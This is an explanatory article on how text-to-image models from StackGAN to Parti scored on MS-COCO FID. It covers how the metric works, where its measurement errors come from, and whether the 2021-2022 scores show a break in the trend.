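# FID scores on MS-COCO from StackGAN to Imagen, and whether they show a break in the trend

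## The benchmark, the score and the question

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. The main metric for the models that appeared between 2016 and 2022 is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a collection of generated images is from a collection of real photographs. Lower scores are better. FID dates from 2017, so researchers scored the 2016 models retroactively. The photographs and descriptions came from MS-COCO (COCO for short), a public dataset of captioned everyday scenes. From the earliest of these models to the latest, the best score fell from about 74 to about 7.

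Two of the later scores are hard to reconcile. In January 2021, *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reported 9.33 for XMC-GAN, a Google model trained on COCO's own pictures and captions. In April 2022, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) reported 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which many people took for a leap. DALL-E 2's score was slightly worse than the one XMC-GAN had achieved fifteen months earlier, but its reception suggests that it was an advance. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Google's rival model Imagen, described recent systems, including DALL-E 2, as having captured widespread public attention.

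Part of the explanation is that XMC-GAN was trained on COCO and DALL-E 2 was not, so their scores come from different tests with the same name. The leading laboratories moved from the first test to the second in 2021, at about the time the pictures visibly improved, which makes it harder to measure how fast they improved.

Whether the scores show a break matters outside image generation because AI forecasters disagree about whether progress is fairly steady or comes in jumps. A jump is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If jumps are common, a trend line is a poor guide to what next year's systems will do. Judging by the images, image generation in 2021 and 2022 looks like a good candidate for a jump, and there are COCO scores for six years of models on nominally the same measure.

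### The task and the photographs

A good image generated from a caption has to look real and match the words. Both are difficult on COCO (Common Objects in Context), because its photographs tend to show several things at once in an ordinary setting. Zhang and colleagues point out that early models that did well on datasets of birds or flowers struggled with such scenes.

Each photograph comes with five captions written by people, averaging about ten and a half words each. Most papers use the 2014 split, which has about 82,000 photographs for training and 40,504 for validation. In the older form of the test, developers train a model on the training photographs and their captions, then give it captions from the validation set, which it was not trained on.

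### Three families of model

The early entries are mostgenerative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random noise and an encoding of the caption into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classes as real. In text-to-image work, the discriminator usually gets the caption too, so it can also reject realistic images that don't match it. In their survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Zhang and Tang (2024) write that GANs are fast because they generate an image in one pass, but that training can be unstable and the output may cover only a limited range of the real data.

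The first DALL-E was an autoregressive model, which generates an image one token after another, much as a language model writes a sentence. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes its two stages. One network learns to compress a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and to turn such a grid back into pixels. A second network, with 12 billion parameters, then learns to continue a caption with its 1,024 image tokens. The compression loses fine detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur. The published results also used reranking, in which DALL-E generated 512 candidates for each caption and a separate model chose among them by scoring how well each image fit the text, so a score obtained this way depends on both models.

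DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models. In training, the developers add random noise to real images and the network learns to recover the originals. To generate an image, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step. Imagen generates a 64 × 64 image, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 256 × 256 and then to 1024 × 1024.

Most of these systems have a setting called the guidance weight. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the caption and once without it, and the sampler combines the two as w × (with caption) + (1 − w) × (without caption). At w = 1 the sampler uses only the captioned estimate. At w = 2 it takes twice the captioned estimate minus the uncaptioned one, which doubles the difference the caption makes. Raising the weight makes pictures follow the text more closely but also makes them more alike. Lack of variety worsens FID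 considerably, so developers choose low weights when they want a good score, such as 1.25 for DALL-E 2's decoder and 1.35 for Imagen's base model.

### How FID works

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, though the paper is mostly about a method for training GANs. The calculation resizes each image to 299 × 299 pixels and passes it through Inception-v3, a network that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. FID uses the output of the network's last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the visual features in the image, rather than the predicted category.

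Every image is now a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and each collection is a cloud of points. For each cloud one works out the mean, m, and the covariance matrix, S, which records how widely the numbers spread and how they vary together. FID then treats each cloud as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that a mean and a covariance fully determine, and takes the distance between the two Gaussians:

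FID = ||m1 − m2||² + Tr(S1 + S2 − 2(S1 S2)^(1/2))

The first term measures how far apart the centres of the clouds are, and the second measures how much the clouds differ in shape or spread. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The formula is easier to follow with one number per image instead of 2,048, because S is then the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The first term is 3² = 9, the second is 4 + 1 − 2√(4 × 1) = 1, and the FID is 10. Suppose another generator matches the mean exactly but produces the same picture every time. Its standard deviation is 0, so its FID is 0 + 4 = 4, entirely because its images lack variety.

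The formula gives a squared distance, as Heusel and colleagues' notation shows, although the literature usually calls it a distance. The more than tenfold fall in the score, from 74 to 7, is therefore a fall of only a little over threefold in the distance.

FID does not measure whether an image matches its caption. Shuffling the generated images among the captions would not change the score, and a model that ignored its captions could in principle score very well by producing varied, COCO-like photos. Most papers therefore add a separate measure of whether image and text agree.

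The score also depends on the kind of photographs in the reference set. To test FID, Heusel and colleagues altered a dataset of celebrity faces in six ways, including adding noise, blur and black rectangles, and FID rose as the alterations increased. One of the six replaced a growing share of the faces with ImageNet photographs of other things, so FID rose even though the new photographs were undamaged. A model trained on images from the wider internet is in a somewhat similar position when COCO is the reference. *CogView2* (2022), which presents such a model, mentions that its training data contain many pictures of single objects, unlike COCO's crowded scenes.

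FID compares only means and covariances, so two quite different distributions can score a perfect 0. In one dimension, a set of images with half its values at −2 and half at 2 has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 2. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a mixture of four Gaussians that FID cannot distinguish from a single one. A result in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) is more troubling for this record. Giving a generator more sampling steps generally improved its individual images, but with COCO as the reference set, FID rose as they improved. With some other reference sets, FID fell as the images improved. The paper connects the effect with reference sets whose images spread over many directions in feature space, which fits a collection as mixed as COCO.

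Many of the same papers also report the Inception Score, an older measure that uses the same kind of classifier. The score is high when the classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. Unlike FID, it does not compare generated images with real photographs, and it is easy to inflate. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a model called CP-GAN scored 52.73, well above the 34.88 for real COCO images, but its FID of 55.82 was the worst in the table.

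### The FID-30K procedure and its sources of error

In FID-30K, the usual form of the test on COCO, researchers draw 30,000 captions from the validation set, generate an image for each, resize the images to 256 × 256 pixels and calculate FID against real validation photographs. Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 random captions a month before the first DALL-E paper, to which *CogView2* traces the benchmark, and they described this as following earlier work. *FisherDistill* (2026) still reports a version of FID-30K.

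The recipe leaves several choices open, including the reference set. Saharia and colleagues compared Imagen's 30,000 images with the full validation set, whereas *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) used 30,000 validation samples. The CogView2 team picked captions of different photographs, because each photograph has five captions and a random draw would include some photographs more than once. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) uses 30,000 captions at 256 × 256 in one experiment and 10,000 at 512 × 512 in another, and a hurried reader could take both results for "the COCO FID".

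The number of images matters because FID is biased. Two samples from the same source will have slightly different means by chance, and because the formula squares the difference, the score comes out above the true value of zero. The covariances add more error of this kind, since a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which FID-30K estimates from 30,000 images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared the training and test halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, which ought to be nearly indistinguishable. The FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, and it was still falling as the sample grew. The same paper proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

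Chong and Forsyth (2019) show in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias need not cancel even if everyone uses 30,000 images. The size of the bias depends on the model, so one model can beat another merely because its bias is smaller. Their remedy is to calculate the score at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite one. Random variation, by contrast, seems too small to matter. In *Ambient Dataloops* (2026), a text-to-image model had a COCO score of 10.11, and when the researchers retrained it from different starting weights, they got 10.14.

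The way images are resized can change an FID score considerably. To shrink an image properly, software has to blur it first, and more strongly the more it shrinks; otherwise fine patterns turn into jagged artefacts. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the resizing functions in the two common FID programs did not adjust the blur in this way. They tested an unchanged generator of faces, which scored 2.98 when both real and generated images were properly resized. When they kept the real images as they were and resized the generated ones with either of the common functions, it scored 7.45. When both sets went through the same faulty function, it scored 2.75, so most of the increase came from the mismatch. Such a mismatch arises easily, because researchers often download ready-made statistics for the real images and process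 only their own output.

File format can similarly distort FID. Parmar and colleagues saved real face photographs as JPEG files at a common default quality and compared them with the uncompressed originals. The FID was 21, although the two sets look the same to a person. For a generator trained on JPEG photographs of churches, lightly compressing the output improved the FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

Parmar and colleagues' experiments used faces, churches and animals, mostly starting from images much larger than 256 × 256, so their exact figures don't apply to COCO, but differences in image processing can still distort comparisons there. The DALL-E team computed FID with code from an earlier model, DM-GAN; *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* used a package called torch-fidelity; and several later papers use clean-fid, which Parmar and colleagues wrote to fix the resizing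 problem. Differences in processing alone could produce a gap of about one point between two papers, like that between XMC-GAN and DALL-E 2. A fall of fifteen points, such as XMC-GAN's improvement on the best earlier model in its own comparison, is much harder to explain that way.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot", which separates the two tests, has changed its meaning. In 2016 Reed and colleagues published the first GAN that generated images from text, and they used the term for categories held back from training. A model might train on captioned pictures of some bird species and then have to generate images of a species that wasn't in its training data. The training and test examples still came from the same dataset, with the same style of photograph and caption.

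From DALL-E in 2021 onwards, a zero-shot score on COCO means that the developers did not train the model on COCO's captioned images. The model is still familiar with the kinds of objects in them, because its training data included hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, with plenty of dogs, buses and kitchens. But it has had no particular chance to learn COCO's look, which is a large part of what FID measures.

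A zero-shot model may still have seen COCO images in training. DALL-E learned from 250 million image-text pairs, which excluded COCO but included part of YFCC100M, the larger photo collection from which COCO's images were drawn. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues searched for duplicates and found that the training data contained about 21% of COCO's validation images, or about 8,500 photographs, though none of the COCO captions. When they recalculated FID without those images, they saw no significant change. DALL-E is therefore zero-shot only in the sense that its developers did not set out to train it on COCO. The DALL-E 2 paper says only that its model is "not directly trained" on COCO's training set. Its table of results, like Imagen's, lists COCO-trained and zero-shot scores in separate columns.

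## Collecting the scores of COCO-trained models, 2016–2022

Among models trained on COCO, published scores run from 74.05 for StackGAN, which appeared in December 2016, to 3.22 for a fine-tuned version of Google's Parti in June 2022. Later papers tend to print these scores in a single column, although different teams measured them. One score came well over a year after its model, from a rival team that downloaded the model and tested it. Fitting a trend requires knowing who generated the images behind each score, when, and from which weights (the network's trained parameters).

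### StackGAN and the start of the record

The GAN that Reed and colleagues published in 2016 generated 64 × 64 pixel images. Larger images were hard for GANs because a generator's early outputs at those sizes have almost nothing in common with real photographs, so the discriminator's feedback does little to improve them. StackGAN generates images in two stages. The first uses an encoding of the caption and random noise to produce a 64 × 64 image with rough shapes and colours. The second uses that image and the caption to produce a 256 × 256 image with defects corrected and detail added.

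StackGAN also varies the caption's encoding during training, giving the generator a random point near that encoding each time it uses the caption. The generator gets many slightly different inputs for the same photograph, which makes up for a shortage of training pairs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas in *StackGAN++* on a dataset of birds, using the Inception Score, where higher is better. The full model scored 3.70, compared with 3.45 when only the first stage received the caption, 3.31 without the random variation, and 3.02 for a single stage generating 256 × 256 images directly.

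StackGAN's retroactive score of 74.05 comes from the StackGAN++ paper, which the same team first posted in October 2017. The team generated images for every caption in the test set, about 200,000 images at five captions per photograph, rather than following the FID-30K procedure. FID's upward bias shrinks as the sample grows, so 30,000 images would probably have given a slightly higher score, but the difference is unlikely to matter for a score this high.

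That paper also introduced StackGAN-v2, which trains generators for three image sizes together. The new version cut the FID on birds from 51.89 to 15.30, but on COCO it scored 81.59, worse than the original, and human raters also ranked it slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that joint training has more trouble converging on complex datasets such as COCO. Starting the COCO record from StackGAN-v2 by mistake would make the later progress look larger than it was.

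Image size also affects FID. In the same paper, Reed and colleagues' older model scores 60.62 on COCO, better than StackGAN's 74.05, although raters clearly preferred StackGAN's images. The older model's score compares 64 × 64 images with 64 × 64 photographs, and there is much less detail to get wrong at that size. Shrinking StackGAN's output to 64 × 64 lowered its FID to 33.88. The record should therefore include only scores at 256 × 256, the size that the later GANs generate, and leave out the 60.62.

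### Attention, memory and objects

StackGAN represents the whole caption as one list of numbers. AttnGAN, from November 2017, also keeps a separate list for each word. As it enlarges the image, it gives each region a mixture of the words, weighted by their relevance to that region. In a landscape, the word "sky" has more influence on the top half of the picture than "grass" does. AttnGAN is also trained using a separate network that scores how well an image matches its caption, down to individual words.

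AttnGAN (2017) has an Inception Score of 25.89 on COCO, compared with 8.45 for StackGAN. The FID usually cited for AttnGAN, 35.49, comes from the 2019 paper *DM-GAN*, for which Zhu, Pan and colleagues ran AttnGAN's released weights to compare it with their own model.

DM-GAN tackles a weakness of drawing in stages, which is that later stages can do little with a bad first image. It adds a memory, which it fills and consults each time it enlarges the picture:

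1. It writes one memory slot per word. A gate looks at the word and at the average features of the current image and decides how much of the word to store.
2. Each location in the image compares itself with every slot, and the similarities become weights that add up to one.
3. The location reads out the weighted sum of the slots.
4. A second gate decides, location by location, how much of this reading to mix into the existing image features.

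Because the first gate depends on the image, DM-GAN can give a word more weight at one stage of refinement than at another, whereas AttnGAN uses the same word encodings throughout. DM-GAN refines the image twice, from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 and then to 256 × 256. Zhu and colleagues reported an FID of 32.64 on COCO, 8% below their figure for AttnGAN. On bird images, FID fell 33%, from 23.98 to 16.09, so the method helped much less with crowded scenes than with single objects.

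OP-GAN, introduced in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter, 2019), is designed for those scenes. It adds object pathways to AttnGAN. The model receives a list of objects and a box showing where each should go. The generator's object pathway starts with an empty feature map, generates features for one object at a time, and adds them inside that object's box. Another part of the network handles the background. The discriminators have object pathways too. In training, the boxes come from COCO's annotations, so OP-GAN is trained on more than images and captions. At test time, another network predicts the boxes.

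OP-GAN relies heavily on its object pathways. Switching them off at test time raises its average FID from 25.80 to 45.79. The 24.70 in the record is the score of the best model from three training runs, and 25.80 is the average of the three. A variant without one of the training losses had a better average, 24.94, so luck as well as design contributed to the 24.70. Still, Hinz and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the average, because most of the other papers give a single number without showing how typical it is.

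### DF-GAN and XMC-GAN

Tao and colleagues first posted DF-GAN in August 2020. It replaces the stack of generators with a single generator that produces the full-size image, and it uses one discriminator. At every layer of the generator, small networks use the caption to calculate how much to scale and shift the image features.

DF-GAN's score of 21.42 is harder to date than the model, because the paper went through several versions before a conference published it in 2022, and the first version may not have included the score. The score was public by November 2021, when *LAFITE* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) quoted it. The XMC-GAN paper of January 2021 leaves DF-GAN out of its comparison and lists OP-GAN's 24.70 as the best earlier result. This suggests that 21.42 was not yet public, although the team may have missed it. The size of XMC-GAN's improvement depends on which of the two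 scores was the best at the time.

XMC-GAN also draws the image in one stage. Its main novelty is a set of contrastive losses, which are training penalties that compare a right match with wrong ones. Suppose a training batch holds M images with their captions. For each image, the system calculates its similarity s to every caption in the batch, and the penalty is

loss = −log( exp(s_own / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ) )

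Here s_own is the similarity between the image and its own caption, the sum runs over all M captions, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If there are four captions and the image is equally similar to all of them, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the right caption has s/τ = 2 and the other three have 0, the fraction is 7.39/10.39, or 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34. An image that fits every caption in the batch equally well therefore has a high loss, even if it looks real.

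XMC-GAN uses four such losses. One matches whole images with whole captions, and another matches regions of the image with single words. The other two require a generated image to resemble the real photograph with the same caption more than it resembles the other photographs in the batch. These two differ only in whether the features they compare come from XMC-GAN's discriminator or from VGG, a network already trained on ImageNet.

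Zhang and colleagues, in the XMC-GAN paper, tested the losses by training a smaller version of the model with different combinations of them:

| Contrastive losses in the smaller model | FID on COCO |
|---|---|
| None | 39.28 |
| Image–caption only | 19.25 |
| Region–word only | 24.38 |
| Image–image, discriminator features only | 29.71 |
| Image–image, VGG features only | 39.58 |
| Both image–image losses | 21.14 |
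| Image–caption and region–word | 14.25 |
| Those two plus discriminator features | 12.96 |
| Those two plus VGG features | 11.12 |
| All four | 11.93 |

Without contrastive losses, the one-stage model scores 39.28, which is worse than AttnGAN. This version had the same long training as the full XMC-GAN, which trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 256, compared with 120 epochs in batches of 10 for DM-GAN. Neither the simpler design nor the longer training can therefore explain the improvement by itself. Most of the gain comes from the two losses that involve text, which together lower the score to 14.25.

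The FID also depended on which network the losses trained. It was 34.70 when they applied only to the generator, 26.63 when they applied only to the discriminator, and 11.34 when they applied to both. AttnGAN's text-matching signal trains only its generator, which may partly explain why it achieved so much less.

VGG and FID's Inception network were both trained on ImageNet, so using the VGG loss to train a generator to match VGG's features might improve its FID more than its images. The ablation limits how large this effect could be, because VGG features had no effect on their own and the model had already reached an FID of 14.25 without them.

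The full XMC-GAN, which has 50% more channels than the test version and uses all four losses, scored 9.33. The larger size may not account for the whole drop from 11.93, because the measuring code probably changed too. The team computed the ablation scores with its own rewrite of the metric in TensorFlow, one of the two main libraries for neural networks. *Multi-Tailed, Multi-Headed, Spatial Dynamic Memory Refined Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Seshadri and Ravindran, 2021) reports that the 9.33 comes from an unofficial program in PyTorch, the other library.

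During training, the XMC-GAN team saved copies of the model and reported the one with the best FID on the validation set, the same set that supplies the test data. Picking the lowest of many noisy scores makes the reported FID slightly too low, so the model looks slightly better than it is. Their paper gives no figure for the effect.

### LAFITE and outside knowledge

LAFITE, from November 2021, combines the existing image generator StyleGAN2 with CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP encodes pictures and texts as lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching text get similar lists. LAFITE feeds CLIP's encoding of the caption into every layer of the generator. A contrastive loss also rewards the generator when, by CLIP's encodings, an image is closer to its own caption than the other images in the batch are.

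Zhou and colleagues designed LAFITE mainly for training without captions. CLIP gives an image and its caption similar encodings, so they added noise to a photograph's encoding and used the result in place of a caption's. Trained this way on COCO's photographs, LAFITE scored 18.04, better than every GAN before XMC-GAN in their comparison. It scored 8.12 when trained with the captions.

Most of LAFITE's performance depends on CLIP. The FID was 29.55 when RoBERTa, a network trained only on text, replaced CLIP. It was about 16 with CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder, which removed the contrastive check on the generator. Switching between two versions of CLIP moved the final score from 8.62 to 8.12, a difference equal to almost half of LAFITE's advantage over XMC-GAN.

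LAFITE counts as COCO-trained because its generator learned from COCO's images and captions, but it also relies on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, several thousand times as many images as COCO's training set contains. XMC-GAN also used pretrained networks, VGG for images and a language model for captions, but neither had learned how images and text correspond. From LAFITE onwards, the COCO-trained scores therefore also reflect the growth of web-scale training, which makes them less separate from the zero-shot scores than listing the two in different columns suggests.

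The last two entries rely even more on data from outside COCO. Meta trained Make-A-Scene, which generates a scene layout along with the picture, on COCO and much larger collections. Parti, an autoregressive model with 20 billion parameters, was trained on web data and then fine-tuned on COCO.

### The assembled record

| Model | First posted | FID | Who measured it | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
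| StackGAN | December 2016 | 74.05 | Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, in StackGAN++ | Measured in 2017, on all test captions |
| AttnGAN | November 2017 | 35.49 | Zhu and colleagues | Measured in 2019, from released weights |
| DM-GAN | April 2019 | 32.64 | Its developers, Zhu and colleagues | The released weights score better |
| OP-GAN | October 2019 | 24.70 | Its developers, Hinz and colleagues | Best of three trainings; the average is 25.80 |
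| DF-GAN | August 2020 | 21.42 | Its developers, as quoted by Zhou and colleagues | The score may be later than the model |
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | 9.33 | Its developers, Zhang and colleagues | Best saved copy on the validation set |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 8.12 | Its developers, Zhou and colleagues | Depends on CLIP |
| Make-A-Scene | March 2022 | 7.55 | Its developers at Meta | Also trained on larger collections |
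| Parti, fine-tuned | June 2022 | 3.22 | Its developers at Google | Trained on web data first |

Each paper is dated by its first version, but its score may come from a later revision. This matters most for DF-GAN.

Copying scores from one paper to the next hides where they came from. Zhou and colleagues write that they took their competitors' results directly from the corresponding papers, but their table gives AttnGAN 33.10 and DM-GAN 27.34, neither of which matches the DM-GAN paper. Hinz and colleagues re-measured both models and got these numbers, which the XMC-GAN paper also uses. A reader who took each model's score from its own paper would see a drop of 7.9 points from DM-GAN to OP-GAN, but the drop is 2.6 when one team measures both.

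### How far measurements of one model differ

AttnGAN and DM-GAN each have published scores from three teams, and DF-GAN has two scores. Hinz et al. and Seshadri and Ravindran both used weights released by the models' developers.

| Model | Score in the record | Hinz and colleagues | Seshadri and Ravindran | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 35.49 | 33.10 | 29.53 | 1.20 |
| DM-GAN | 32.64 | 27.34 | 24.24 | 1.35 |
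| DF-GAN | 21.42 | – | 33.29 | 1.55 |

Some of the spread in scores comes from the code used to compute FID. Seshadri and Ravindran point out that the official TensorFlow program and the unofficial PyTorch one load different weights for the Inception network, and so give different scores for the same images. They argue that only the official version has evidence that its scores agree with human judgement, and they used it for all their measurements. Their scores are 11% lower than those of Hinz and colleagues for both AttnGAN and DM-GAN, and a gap this consistent suggests a difference in measurement rather than in the models.

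The scores may also vary because teams use different reference photographs. Hinz and colleagues used the whole validation set but note that some other teams use only the photographs whose captions they gave the generator.

DM-GAN's FID probably improved partly because its developers released a better model than the one in their paper. Between the DM-GAN paper and the re-measurement by Hinz and colleagues, AttnGAN's FID fell by 7% but DM-GAN's fell by 16%. If only the code had changed, the two would probably have fallen by similar amounts. DM-GAN's Inception Score also rose from 30.49 to 32.32, and its R-precision, the share of generated images for which a matching program picks the right caption out of 100, rose from about 88.6% to 91.9%. AttnGAN got slightly worse on both. The paper's figure of 32.64 is therefore the safer FID to record for April 2019.

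DF-GAN is the most puzzling case. Seshadri and Ravindran's score for it is 33.29, more than 50% higher than the published 21.42, though their scores for the other two models are lower than anyone else's. Switching to the official program cannot easily explain an increase. Perhaps the released weights belonged to a different version of the model. DF-GAN's rank is therefore uncertain, since the published score makes it the best GAN before XMC-GAN and the higher score puts it behind AttnGAN.

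Scores vary much less within a single team. When Hinz and colleagues repeated the measurement on one trained OP-GAN, with new images, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.09. Across three trainings, the standard deviation was 1.01, about 4% of the score. This is much more than the 0.03 between the two trainings in *Ambient Dataloops*, perhaps because GAN training is less stable. The XMC-GAN paper reports both 11.93 and 11.34 for what appears to be the same test model, a gap of 5%.

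These figures give a rough error band, expressed here as a factor because FID scores vary more in proportion than by a fixed amount. DF-GAN's two scores, 21.42 and 33.29, have a geometric mean of 26.7, and each lies a factor of 1.25 from it. The same calculation gives 1.10 for AttnGAN and 1.16 for DM-GAN, so a factor of 1.25 in either direction covers every measurement in the table. If two teams each measure a different model, their scores could differ by a factor of up to 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, even if the models are equally good. When one team measures both models, a difference of more than about 10% is probably real.

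This band is based on only three models, all with scores above 20, and it may be too narrow for scores below 10. A mismatch in image processing that adds one point matters little for AttnGAN but makes up an eighth of LAFITE's score.

By this standard, three of the eight steps in the record are too large to attribute to measurement. The score fell by a factor of 2.1 from StackGAN to AttnGAN, 2.3 from DF-GAN to XMC-GAN, and 2.3 from Make-A-Scene to the fine-tuned Parti. The steps from OP-GAN to DF-GAN, from XMC-GAN to LAFITE and from LAFITE to Make-A-Scene are all factors below 1.2, so the record is not enough to establish that any of them was a real improvement in FID.

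The gains from AttnGAN to DM-GAN and from DM-GAN to OP-GAN are also small, but they are better supported because in each comparison the same team measured both models. All three teams in the table put DM-GAN ahead of AttnGAN, by 8% to 18%. Hinz and colleagues put OP-GAN ahead of DM-GAN by 10% in their best training run and by 6% on average.

No one has independently re-measured XMC-GAN's score. Seshadri and Ravindran wanted to do so with the official program in 2021 but could not, because the model's weights were not public. The largest improvement by any GAN in the record since 2017 has therefore been measured only by the model's developers. Even so, the improvement on DF-GAN would disappear only if the true score were about 21 instead of 9.33, an error of a factor of 2.3. The largest disagreement in the table of repeated measurements is a factor of 1.55.

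## Collecting the zero-shot scores, 2021–2022

The zero-shot record covers only the sixteen months from February 2021 to June 2022, when eight successive models lowered the best score from about 27.5 to 7.23. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Google's Parti, has the fullest list of scores. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes the diffusion model that OpenAI built between DALL-E and DALL-E 2. *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) reports a zero-shot score for Meta's model as well as the COCO-trained score of 7.55.

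| Model | First posted | Zero-shot FID | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | February 2021 | About 27.5–28 | Its developers published a chart, not a number |
| CogView | May 2021 | 27.1 | Gafni and colleagues list 32.20 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 26.94 | Depends on CLIP |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | 12.24 | Guidance weight chosen for the best FID |
| Make-A-Scene | March 2022 | 11.84 | Its tokenizers trained partly on COCO photographs |
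| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 10.39 | Research version, not the public product |
| Imagen | May 2022 | 7.27 | Google did not release the model |
| Parti | June 2022 | 7.23 | Best of 16 images per caption; not released |

Judging by the repeated GAN measurements, the scores of two equally good models could differ by a factor of up to about 1.56 when different teams measure them. Between successive models, only the step from LAFITE to GLIDE, a factor of 2.2, is larger than that. The first three scores are within about 2% of one another, so there was no measurable progress for nine months, and then the score more than halved in a single month. Imagen improves on DALL-E 2 by a factor of 1.43, which differences in measurement could explain, but its improvement on GLIDE, a factor of 1.68, is harder to explain that way. Imagen and Parti are effectively tied.

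The table includes only models that improved on the best earlier zero-shot score. It therefore omits CogView2, which scored 24.0 in April 2022, and Latent Diffusion, the system in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Latent Diffusion qualifies as zero-shot because its training data was LAION-400M, a public web collection, but its best score of 12.63 is slightly worse than that of GLIDE, which appeared in the same month.

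Microsoft's NÜWA scored 12.9 in November 2021, but its developers appear to have fine-tuned it on COCO, which would put it among the COCO-trained models rather than the zero-shot ones. The papers on GLIDE, Make-A-Scene, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti all leave it out of their FID tables. If the score is zero-shot, the large drop would move from December to November 2021 and stay about the same size.

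Make-A-Scene's FID of 11.84 is easy to compare with the wrong scores because these papers use "filtered" in two ways. Make-A-Scene uses it for a model trained without COCO's training set. GLIDE uses it for a score computed after removing validation photographs that resemble the model's training images, which changed GLIDE's score from 12.24 to 12.89. The DALL-E 2 paper lists 11.84 in the same "filtered" column as GLIDE's 12.89 and DALL-E 2's 10.87, but the comparable scores are probably the unfiltered ones, 12.24 for GLIDE and 10.39 for DALL-E 2.

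### Models that write an image as tokens

DALL-E, CogView, Make-A-Scene and Parti are all autoregressive, and each has a tokenizer, a network that converts images to tokens and back. A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, too many to generate one by one, and DALL-E's token grid has 192 times fewer entries. At each position, the main network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and these scores determine each token's probability of being drawn. Because the draw is random, the same caption produces a different image each time, which is why reranking is worthwhile.

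CogView, a Chinese system, uses much the same design with a different kind of tokenizer. Gafni and colleagues list scores of 32.20 for its 256 × 256 version and 36.53 for its 512 × 512 version, both without reranking. They seem to have measured these themselves from the released models. The lack of reranking may explain part of the gap between 32.20 and the 27.1 usually cited, but differences in measurement code could also contribute.

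Make-A-Scene adds a step between the caption and the picture. Its main network has 4 billion parameters and learned from 35 million image-text pairs. It works with three kinds of token in a fixed order:

1. Up to 256 tokens hold the caption.
2. The next 256 hold a scene layout, a map that labels each area of the picture as, say, sky, tree or part of a face. The network can generate this map, or the user can supply a sketch.
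3. The last 1,024 hold the image.

The generated image does not have to match the layout, because training includes no penalty for departing from it. Gafni and colleagues also changed the tokenizer to preserve more detail where people tend to look. During its training, a face-recognition network compared each original face with its reconstruction, and any difference increased the penalty.

The team added these parts one at a time and measured the COCO-trained version after each:

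| Version of Make-A-Scene | FID on COCO |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.01 |
| With scene layout | 19.16 |
| With face-aware tokenizer as well | 14.45 |
| With guidance as well | 7.55 |

The layout, which the paper is named after, made the FID score slightly worse. Guidance nearly halved the score, and it requires no new design and only a brief extra round of training.

Even the zero-shot version of Make-A-Scene has probably learned from COCO's photographs. Gafni and colleagues trained the tokenizers for layouts and images on two web collections and COCO, and they mention no separate tokenizers for the zero-shot version, whose main network never trained on COCO. The part of the system that produces the final pixels may therefore have learned what COCO's photographs look like. The paper doesn't indicate how much this helped.

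Parti treats the task as translation from English into image tokens. Its main network has 20 billion parameters, split between an encoder that processes the caption and a larger decoder that generates 1,024 image tokens. The team trained the separate tokenizer in two stages. A small version first learned the set of 8,192 possible tokens. The team then froze that set and trained a much larger network, with about 600 million parameters, to turn tokens into pixels. This made sharper pictures possible without retraining the main network.

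Parti's training data came from three collections with about 4.8 billion images. The largest, with about 4 billion, had labels instead of ordinary captions, so Parti was trained on either those labels or captions generated by another model. The term "image-text pairs" therefore covers rather different material for Parti than for DALL-E.

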